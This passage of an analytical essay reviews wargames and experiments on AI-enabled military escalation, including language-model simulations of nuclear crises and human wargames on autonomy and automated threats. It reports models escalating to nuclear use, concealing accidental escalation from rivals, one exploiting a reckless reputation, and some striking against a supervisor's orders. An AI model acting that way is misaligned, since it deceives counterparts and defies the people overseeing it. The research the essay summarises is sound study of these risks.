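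Washington and Beijing have made more progress on communication. Besides the AI incident channel and a dialogue due in November, their September summit produced an agreement to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) said they would sign it "as soon as possible".

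Officers from both countries met in Washington on November 2 and 3. The American account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions additional channels and faster communication but not AI. China's defence ministry spoke of avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation", according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Neither account reports that the two sides had signed the memorandum. The two militaries met again from November 18 to 20, this time in Shanghai, and reviewed how they had applied the 2014 rules for air and sea encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

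Wider regulation looks less likely. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported the two presidents' disagreement on November 19, a day before Bessent announced their understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

It is unclear whether the incident channel would cover a clash between automated weapons. Lonergan quotes the White House describing it as a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. Bessent has spoken of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A decades-old ship defence system that fires at sea clutter might fit neither description. As of November 17, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after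 an alert, including whether automated forces would hold their fire while officials talked.

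## Simulated crises played by machines on both sides

The models so far start from assumptions about how each side responds and derive the consequences. Researchers can also put a machine in charge of each side, start a simulated crisis and record the moves. RAND did this in the 1980s with the RAND Strategy Assessment System, which simulated a worldwide war between the superpowers. Programs called the Red Agent and the Blue Agent could stand in for the Soviet and American teams. They followed rules written by analysts, who could swap in a more cautious or more aggressive leadership to see how the war changed.

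When one of these programs escalated, an analyst could look up the rule that caused it. But the programs could do only what their designers had thought of, so the games were mostly a way to explore the designers' assumptions.

Current research uses language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write answers to written prompts. Developers don't write a rule for each situation, so a model can read a description of a crisis and choose a move its developers never considered. But this also means there is no rule to look up afterwards that explains the move.

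### The first games with language models

This work largely began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which tested five language models. In each simulation, the same model ran all eight invented countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Some simulations opened with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no incident. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

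All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Even in games with no opening incident, the average escalation score for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up 0.2 per cent of its actions in those games, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. They made up 7 per cent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

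Even the scenario that opened without an incident contained a source of conflict, because each nation's description included goals, and some nations wanted to overturn an international order that others wanted to keep. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study how the models behave without conflicting goals.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated 21 nuclear crises totaling 329 turns. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. The models led two invented states based loosely on the Cold War superpowers, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army.

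In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender, through protests and conventional attacks, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each model committed to its move before seeing the other's. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game.

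In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, which began with a strike on a military target. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a simulated accident escalated to all-out war.

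The 95 per cent figure may overstate deliberate nuclear use. It counts every game in which at least one action reached a certain rung, but two of the higher rungs are threats that involve no firing. Accidents could also raise an action to that rung or above. In one of his analyses, Payne counted only 28 actions, out of roughly 600, that were at or above this rung and were followed by another turn.

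Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models knew that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever then held more territory would win. The deadline games reversed the fortunes of two models:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
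| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The wins leave out games between two copies of the same model.)

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back and lost ground to rivals that did not. It reached nuclear use in 17 per cent of these games. With a deadline, it did so in every game, often near the end and against rivals that had learned to predict restraint. Payne suggests that training to avoid harm had given the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

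Payne acknowledges that the deadline was not the only difference, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that defeat would destroy their regime and that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to these stakes. The best evidence for an effect of the deadline itself comes from a contest over mineral deposits, where GPT-5.2 still reached nuclear use in both of its games. That evidence is limited, because there were only two games and the winner took all the minerals, so the stakes may have influenced GPT-5.2 there too.

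Payne included the accidents to test how models handle unintended escalation. Any action from a nuclear warning upwards had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being carried out one to three rungs higher than the model had chosen. The model was then told that this was an accident, while its rival was shown only the action. Accidents happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games.

No model ever disclosed to its rival that an action had been unintended, although the prompts suggested considering it. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate and as evidence of the other side's character. Gemini, playing against a copy of itself, chose to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it. Unlike fleet A's radar software, these models had information about their own mistakes, but they did not use it to calm the crisis. Admitting an accident might not have helped much, since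 an aggressor could also claim one.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing badly. Models sometimes became less violent, but the most conciliatory action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming" and wonders whether training makes escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or whether the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

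The scoring suggests a simpler explanation for the models' refusal to concede. Concessions were at the bottom of the ladder, so a side that made one lost territory unless its rival conceded at least as much. No outcome counted as a success for both sides. Refusing to concede was sensible under those rules, and it reveals little about what the same models would do if the scoring rewarded peace.

The same scenario could turn out very differently depending on which models played it. In a crisis that tested an alliance, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same crisis for the full 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. All these games ran at the same pace, so the difference came from how strongly the players responded, which is what Richardson's reaction coefficients represent.

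### A game with only two moves

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, removed almost all of this detail. In each round, a player either attacks or does nothing. The outcomes rank as in the prisoner's dilemma, but any attack ends the game, so nobody can retaliate in a later round. The game therefore tests the decision to strike first, not the exchange that might follow.

Four models, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, each played 20 games under each of four conditions, which makes 320 games. Every game stopped after ten rounds at most, but the players knew this in only one condition. The share of games that ended in war varied widely:

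| Condition | All models | GPT-5 | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 95% | 0% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% | 100% | 30% |
| Two players, known to end after ten rounds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% | 90% | 0% |

When the players know which round is last, the result follows the textbook argument. In the last round they have no future cooperation to protect, so each does better to attack. A player that expects an attack in round ten then has reason to attack in round nine, and so on back to round one. Three quarters of these games ended in war in the first round. Sonnet, which had never attacked in the ordinary two-player game, went to war every time.

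This resembles GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines, and it suggests that pausing automated responses could be risky if both sides know when the pause will end. But real governments usually have to deal with each other after a crisis, which gives them a reason for restraint that these players lacked.

War was more common with three players partly because there was one more player that might attack. If each model had attacked exactly as often as it did in the two-player games, about 71 per cent of the three-player games would have ended in war. The actual share was ten percentage points higher because of more aggressive play, mostly by Sonnet. Some models wrote that they were worried another player would defect first.

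Allowing messages reduced the war rate by more than a third. Players could read their rival's messages only from the second round onwards, but 33 of the 34 wars in games with messages began in the first round, as did 51 of the 52 wars in the ordinary two-player games. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came before any player had read a rival's message, so persuasion was probably not the cause. The prospect of communicating seems to have made some models more patient. Messages may also have helped to keep the peace in games that got through the first round without a war. One copy of GPT-5 proposed that neither side attack without announcing it a round earlier.

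Chupilkin presents the games as a way to test theoretical mechanisms and does not claim that states would behave like this. But the models were almost certainly trained on books and papers about the prisoner's dilemma, and Gemini named the method of reasoning backwards from the last round before applying it. A model that repeats the textbook answer will match the theory even if the theory does not describe how anyone behaves in a crisis.

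### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, expected their AI players to escalate and at first saw them avoid war. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), they describe a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. They ran it in three versions:

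1. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely. They held nuclear demonstrations but found a way out of the crisis.
2. Red received additional tactical nuclear weapons. The two sides again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
3. Red received an explicit objective, which was to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This time the game turned nuclear.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the contrast could be partly luck. Unlike Payne's game, theirs assigned no goals at first and never offered a menu of moves. They say they do not know which of these differences mattered. But their third version suggests that an assigned goal can be enough to cause escalation even when players are free to invent their own moves.

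League and Dawson see three possible sources of escalation. The first is the models, as Payne thinks. The second is the text the models learned from. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, two researchers they quote, argue that this text is full of coercion and nuclear strategy and has relatively little on de-escalation. Rivera and colleagues had already suggested something similar, since scholars of international relations mostly study how conflicts escalate. The third, which League and Dawson suspect, is the design of the games.

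Differences between models are the easiest to demonstrate. GPT-5 went to war in 95 per cent of Chupilkin's ordinary two-player games, and Sonnet went to war in none. Both had the same instructions and the same outcomes to choose from, so the design of the game alone cannot explain the gap.

The influence of the training text is harder to isolate, because developers rarely disclose what text they train their models on. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides indirect evidence. Touchent asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on its last move against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one scenario, the country was sure to win without a nuclear strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike anyway in 93 per cent of runs when the prompt told it to reason in English, and in 37 per cent when the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese.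 When reasoning in Japanese, it often raised moral concerns that the prompt had not mentioned.

Touchent thinks Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the bombings of 1945, may have influenced the models. That would fit the training-text explanation, but he could not inspect the models' training text. GPT-5.2 and four other models, however, launched in most runs whatever language they used.

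Several of these findings may result from the design of the game. Payne's scoring rewarded the side that escalated further, and Touchent told the model in the prompt that its leaders expected it to win. Models appear much more restrained when they have no opponent to beat. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios and asked them to choose one of five recommendations for each. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

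GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and this benchmark, so a difference in models does not fully explain the contrast. The contrast is also smaller than it looks, because each game gives players many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it. Repetition can therefore explain a good part of the gap between 2 and 95 per cent. The opponent, the stakes and the scoring could account for the rest.

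Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among the failures of open-ended wargames with language models. If a model acts as referee and decides what an ambiguous move achieved, its decision can escalate the crisis even when the players did not intend this. The danger is greater with free-form moves than with moves chosen from a menu, because the referee has to interpret what a player wrote.

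League and Dawson propose an experiment that would settle part of the question. It would use one fixed version of one model and one scenario, and vary whether players pick from a menu or write their own moves, and whether they choose their goals or receive them. They think the four combinations would need a few hundred runs in total. If escalation appeared only when the game assigned a goal, earlier studies would have been measuring the effect of their own rules. If it appeared in all four combinations, the model or its training text would be the more likely cause.

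The experiment could not separate those two because a single model can't be tested apart from its training text. Their later proposal to compare many models would help, but a proper test would need models that differ in little except their training text.

I think the evidence so far suggests that the rules and goals strongly affect how much escalation a game produces, and that the choice of model strongly affects who escalates under given rules. This is only partly reassuring for armed forces, because a military system would normally receive an objective from its commanders and choose from a list of permitted actions, so it would resemble League and Dawson's third version more than the first.

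### Instructions that reduce escalation

If an instruction to win can cause escalation, another instruction might prevent it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this in a version of Rivera's eight-nation game with no opening incident. They ran each variant ten times with one small model, Mistral-7B. They chose this model partly because its developer had done less than others to train it against harmful answers, which they thought made the test hard.

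The most effective change was an instruction for each nation to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting. This cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear strikes. Asking nations to balance their objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28 per cent. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent, so telling the model about the danger was less useful than making it reason about how to avoid it.

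Making the model's answers less random also helped. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 1 to almost zero cut the score by 48 per cent. The average fell as well as the spread, so the removal of rare, extreme choices was probably not the only cause.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their results do not support a conclusion that strong. Even with the best instruction, escalation still increased over the 14 days, though to a lower level, and a small model from 2023 or 2024 is a weak guide to its successors. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2025 study of twelve models in which some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Instructions can also have unintended effects. In Touchent's scenario of certain victory, Claude launched in 40 per cent of runs under the ordinary English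 prompt, and in 93 per cent when it was also ordered to write out all its analysis in English.

Calming instructions also pose a strategic problem, because a government can write them only for its own machines, whereas all eight nations in Elbaum and Panter's game received the same one. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 held back and lost to both of its rivals, which suggests what might happen if only one side is restrained. Payne's scoring penalized restraint unusually harshly, but a government that fears the same result will hesitate to calm its own system unless it can see that its rival has done so too. An experiment could test this directly by giving the instruction to one side and then to both.

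Even a well-instructed model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A rival that had studied such a system closely would still have trouble predicting it, and a single successful test would be poor evidence that its instructions worked.

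### Newer models and national identity

These results could soon be out of date. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presented the nuclear benchmark on December 3, but the models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, already have successors. Payne also expected newer versions to replace the models he used soon and to behave differently.

An informal test from November covers some of the newer models, but it asks for single decisions and has no opposing player. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) told models that an enemy was about to kill 1,000 of their civilians and that they could prevent it only with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when acting for the United States against China, but never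 when the countries were swapped and the wording was otherwise unchanged.

Fitoussi did not find this pattern in Claude Opus 5.5, a related model of the same generation. The behavior of one version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to the behavior of even the most closely related models.

In the larger benchmark, recommendations also depended on which country the model was advising. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. They caution that some of this may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. Whatever the cause, if two rivals bought the same model, it could respond more strongly for one than for the other. Formal models that assume identical sides, such as the symmetrical examples of Richardson's equations, would then describe the rivalry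 poorly even though both sides use the same software.

### Turns without a clock

In all of these games, the simulation pauses while the players decide. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words in 329 turns, or roughly 1,200 words per player per turn. Rivera and colleagues made each turn one day and assumed that actions take effect immediately. Such games can test how a machine judges a crisis and how two machines' judgements interact, but not the effects of machine speed.

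A deadline in turns limits how many moves a player has left but not how long it can consider each one, so it doesn't create time pressure. A twelve-turn crisis could represent twelve seconds or twelve months, and the models would make the same choices if the prompt were the same. The reversal in Payne's results and the universal war in Chupilkin's games with a known end are therefore evidence about the effect of having a last move, and they would apply equally to a slow crisis with a fixed end.

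A simulation that tests the effect of speed would have to keep running while the players decide. A side that needs one second to respond could act several times before a side that needs ten seconds can act once. Human supervisors could cancel an action only if they read about it in time. Researchers could change only the delays, keeping the models, goals and weapons the same, to check the prediction from Richardson's equations that fast reactions are most dangerous when restraint is delayed.

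Language models might also be poor stand-ins for the systems that handle the fastest exchanges. A ship's defence system with 90 seconds to stop a missile applies fixed rules to radar data, so in this respect it is more like RAND's Red and Blue Agents than a language model that writes at length before each move. Language models are more likely to advise the commanders who choose those rules, or to recommend the next step after the first shots.

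## Wargames and experiments with human decision-makers

People choose the rules that a ship's defence system applies and decide what to do after it has fired. Researchers study both decisions by putting officers, officials or ordinary citizens into a fictional crisis. In a wargame, players usually work in teams and make a series of choices as the story develops. In a survey experiment, many people each read a short scenario, and the researchers randomly vary one detail to see whether it changes the answers.

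### Autonomy settings as signals

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND reported on a wargame in which the forces included AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used the settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

These two results may well be connected. Suppose fleet A's commander stops requiring approval for each shot, lets the system fire unless an officer objects, and makes sure that fleet B knows. The change impresses B because it is dangerous, but it also removes the minute in which an officer might have noticed that an apparent missile was only sea clutter. If B responds by loosening its own controls, both fleets lose that check when the crisis is most tense. The exchange can speed up even if neither commander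 wants it to, because the change that sends the signal also removes the delay.

A government may loosen its control over a weapon because the risk will frighten its rival. This complicates the argument that governments will delegate less as delegation becomes more dangerous.

RAND also tentatively concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that switching to uncrewed systems may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. The second conclusion gives some reason to doubt Leys's worry that robotic sentries in Korea would make the American promise to defend the South less believable.

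A single exploratory game can show that a sequence of events is possible when real people make the decisions, but it gives little indication of how often that sequence would occur. An outcome that would occur in only one such game in twenty still has a 5 per cent chance of occurring if the game is played once. A game played in a conference room also has no real autonomous weapons, so a referee or a rule has to decide how they react. The machines in the game may therefore overreact because the designers expect them to.

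An article in War on the Rocks argues that when people play a wargame only once or twice, much of its value lies in showing how they reach their decisions. On that view, RAND's most useful result is how the players used autonomy settings, because it reveals a motive for delegation unrelated to the need to react quickly.

### How much authority to give a fleet's machine

Researchers at Stanford University have run a larger game about the same choice. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American carrier group. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis.

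In the first move, each team recommended a response and set the rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether the weapon was highly accurate and whether its crew was well trained. In the second move, the teams learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. They then had to respond to China, which wanted either to escalate or to maintain the status quo.

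China's attitude affected what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect. The sample is too small to tell whether experts give a bad weapon as much freedom as a good one, which would be alarming. If half of the 48 teams had the accurate weapon, a test would more often than not miss a rise from 50 to 75 per cent in the share of teams choosing a given option.

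*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a version of the game that Keating played in autumn 2025 with political staffers and China specialists. His team played advisers to President Xi. A Chinese commander asked permission to turn on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the area and choose a response faster than any person. The hub had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. If that figure applied separately to each contact the hub classified, it would have a 64 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 20 contacts.

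Keating's team turned the hub on but required a human order before it could fire. Every other group also kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. These choices support the critics of the flash war claim, at least for senior advisers with time to talk. In RAND's game, by contrast, players used autonomy to send a message. A commander who wants to look determined has a reason to relax a setting that a committee would have good reason to keep strict if it saw the setting as a safety measure.

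The scenario unfolded the same way however strict the human control was. A few days later in the scenario, the hub malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed some of the people on board. Because the malfunction was scripted, it is not evidence that human control fails. The game can therefore be used to measure how much control people want, but not how much good that control would do.

The published version has the same limitation, because a team's choices in the first move did not affect the second. George Mason University adapted the game in December 2023 so that China responded to what each team did, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024). One team was human and the other was a generative AI system.

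### Experts compared with language models

Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models simulate the discussions and decisions of whole teams. They found no significant difference from the experts in how often GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, the comparison would miss some real differences.

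In some other ways, the models were less aggressive than the experts. In the first move, all three were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to use the AI weapon, but only to pick targets automatically. GPT-3.5 was more likely than these two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the weapon operate fully automatically.

Unexpectedly, adding the president's priorities to the instructions made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often and made GPT-4 less likely to choose either of two options for holding fire. Avoiding escalation was one of the priorities, but it came last, after protecting American lives and ships. The result fits League and Dawson's suspicion that assigned goals cause much of the escalation in games between language models.

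The simulated teams were poor imitations of human ones. Whether the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The players also agreed with each other in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", whereas a doubtful member of a real team can slow the others down. These models are now several generations old, so their preferences matter less than the warning that language models cannot simply replace people in wargames.

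### Knowing what the rival's machines can do

In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested the claim that AI makes crises more dangerous. Twenty-nine players with at least ten years of national security experience took part in two exercises in early 2023. They all played Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally against a nuclear rival, Purple State. The designers randomly chose which players received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and kept everything else the same.

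In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 covering diplomacy, information, economic pressure and military action. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and no player chose only military options. CSIS concluded that this conflicts with the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

That conclusion is much too strong for the evidence. With about 15 players in each group, a test would miss a rise from 50 to 75 per cent about seven times in ten. The players in each room also discussed the crisis together, so their answers were not independent. Most importantly, both groups faced a rival with AI, and the exercise compared players who knew this with players who did not. It did not include a rival without AI or give players less time to decide.

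In the discussions, players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, but realised that Purple's automated warning systems might not be able to tell a show of resolve from preparation for an attack. In this early phase, players who did not know what Purple's AI could do worried more about such a misreading and wanted more direct diplomatic contact.

CSIS expects the effect to reverse once fighting has begun, when gaps in intelligence about the enemy's algorithms would make escalation more likely. In the later rounds, Purple attacked Green's ally and then Green's own early-warning radars and airfields, and players had to choose which part of Purple's military network to hit in return. If a rival has a system like the Soviet Perimeter, which is usually described as treating lost communication links as one condition for retaliation, an attack meant to slow its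 conventional forces could meet part of the test for a nuclear launch.

Purple's moves were fixed in advance, so it would have escalated whatever Green did. This made the players' answers easy to compare, but it also ruled out the spiral that the formal models describe.

### When the loss is a drone

Machines can also change how people react to a loss. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg gave national security professionals simulated crises in which the opponent had shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Losing a drone led to more restrained responses, and he supported this result with a survey experiment and a historical case.

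President Trump's response when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019 fits this pattern. He called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

In the terms used earlier, replacing crews with machines lowers r, the average number of further hostile acts that each act provokes. Suppose r is 0.8 when an incident kills people and 0.6 when it only destroys a drone. Each incident then leads to an average of 5 hostile acts, counting the first, in the first case and 2.5 in the second. But drones may also make incidents more common, because a government risks less by sending one into disputed airspace. With these figures, drones would reduce the total number of hostile acts only if incidents became less than twice as common.

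The restraint also depends on a person or a rule taking account of who was aboard. Fleet B's system would have fired at A's ship whether the ship had a crew of 300 or none, and whether B had lost a destroyer or a drone. If governments automate the response as well as the aircraft, they must write the restraint into the system's rules to keep it.

The same effect weakens deterrence. An enemy has less reason to leave a force alone if destroying it provokes little retaliation, which may be why RAND found that crewed systems deter better.

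### Automated nuclear threats and the British Parliament

Games like these do not show whether people believe a threat more when a machine will carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, studied this question with two samples of the British public and one sample of members of Parliament. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops in Estonia.

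In the first survey, some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision to launch. The others read that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO's response, and that a computer would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would carry out its threat and said whether Britain should join a NATO attack anyway.

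The second survey left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because those sentences might have exaggerated the contrast. The MPs received this milder wording. Because there were few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, October 2024 (117 people) |
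|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO attacks | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No; about 39% in both versions |
| Less support for attacking | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| A mistaken launch seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed attacking when the threat was automated, compared with 11 per cent when Putin kept control. But between 42 and 47 per cent supported an attack in each version. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

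These numbers are puzzling because, in the models of commitment, a machine deters an attack only to the extent that an attack makes it more likely to fire. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use after a NATO attack by 12 points, but it raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch without an attack by 13. Backing down would not remove the danger of a mistaken launch. Under these models, automation should therefore have given people almost no additional reason to back down, but more of them wanted to do so.

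They may have expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO gave in, or they may have found the machine frightening. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a greater fear of accidents could itself push the target to concede.

The MPs' answers are even harder to reconcile with the theory. They thought an automated threat was no more likely to end in nuclear use than an ordinary one, but they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so worried more about the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that a retreat would be easier to justify to voters because the machine was unprecedented. If the second explanation is right, an automated threat works partly by giving the other side an excuse to back down, which the game of chicken doesn't include.

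The two versions differed in more than automation. In the automated one, Putin made an additional public announcement, and the system would respond to the deployment of strike aircraft as well as their use. A threat that is easier to trigger should seem more likely to end in a launch even if a person controls it, so some of the effect on the public may come from the trigger rather than the automation.

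An earlier version of the work, *Out of the Loop* (2025), also tests a vague threat that does not mention nuclear weapons. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and effective than the vague one, whether or not a machine controlled the launch. Compared with the vague threat, automated threats also made the public see Russia as more dangerous and support more military spending. They had no such effect compared with an explicit threat in which Putin controlled the launch, so most of this backlash seems to come from threatening nuclear war.

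Respondents in these surveys were told that the system exists and is on. A real rival would have to consider that the claim might be a bluff, which is the greatest obstacle to such a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz think a reasonable chance that the claim is true may be enough to make the rival consider backing down. Their evidence doesn't test this, because no respondent had to judge whether Putin was lying.

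Only one side automates in this scenario, and respondents had as long as they liked to answer, so the results concern commitment rather than speed. If they hold for real governments, leaders have a reason to want automatic systems even when a person would have plenty of time to decide.

### Officers who receive a machine's advice

The experts in Stanford's game wanted a person to approve each shot. Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that such approval does not remove the dangers. In a Lawfare podcast, he asked what it means to have a human in the loop if all of that person's information comes from AI.

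*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could keep or change their answer.

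The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. In only the rounds with wrong advice, and after adjustment for differences between the groups, the figures are about 8 and 18 per cent.

Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to the adviser's stated reliability. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6 per cent of the time when told testing was still under way. Civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases.

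Some of the gap may reflect skill at the task more than trust in machines. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Civilians who were guessing had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they cannot show that military training caused it. They surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had much more experience with AI.

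Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This probably overstates the distrust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer the person had already given, and keeping that answer is not aversion. With five easier rounds each, and AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, the 702 civilians would have had about 1,580 rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,592 that the analysis covers.

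Distrust of machines can kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting, under extreme stress, correct information from the ship's combat system.

The experiment gave people favourable conditions for catching a machine's mistake. They looked at the aircraft and gave their own answer before they saw the AI's answer. An officer on fleet A would see the radar software's output first, and might have nothing else to look at. The cadets also earned a small amount of course credit for finishing the survey and faced no penalty for hitting the wrong aircraft. The design could not test whether people overlook a threat when the machine raises no alarm.

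Even officers who always recognized bad advice would have a limited effect on an exchange between two forces. In the sea-clutter incident, an alert officer on A could have stopped the first launch, but an officer checking the later detection of B's missiles would have found no error and approved the response. Training against automation bias therefore helps officers catch the mistake that starts an escalation, but it doesn't stop them from acting on the accurate detections that continue it.

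### Deciding in advance through a machine

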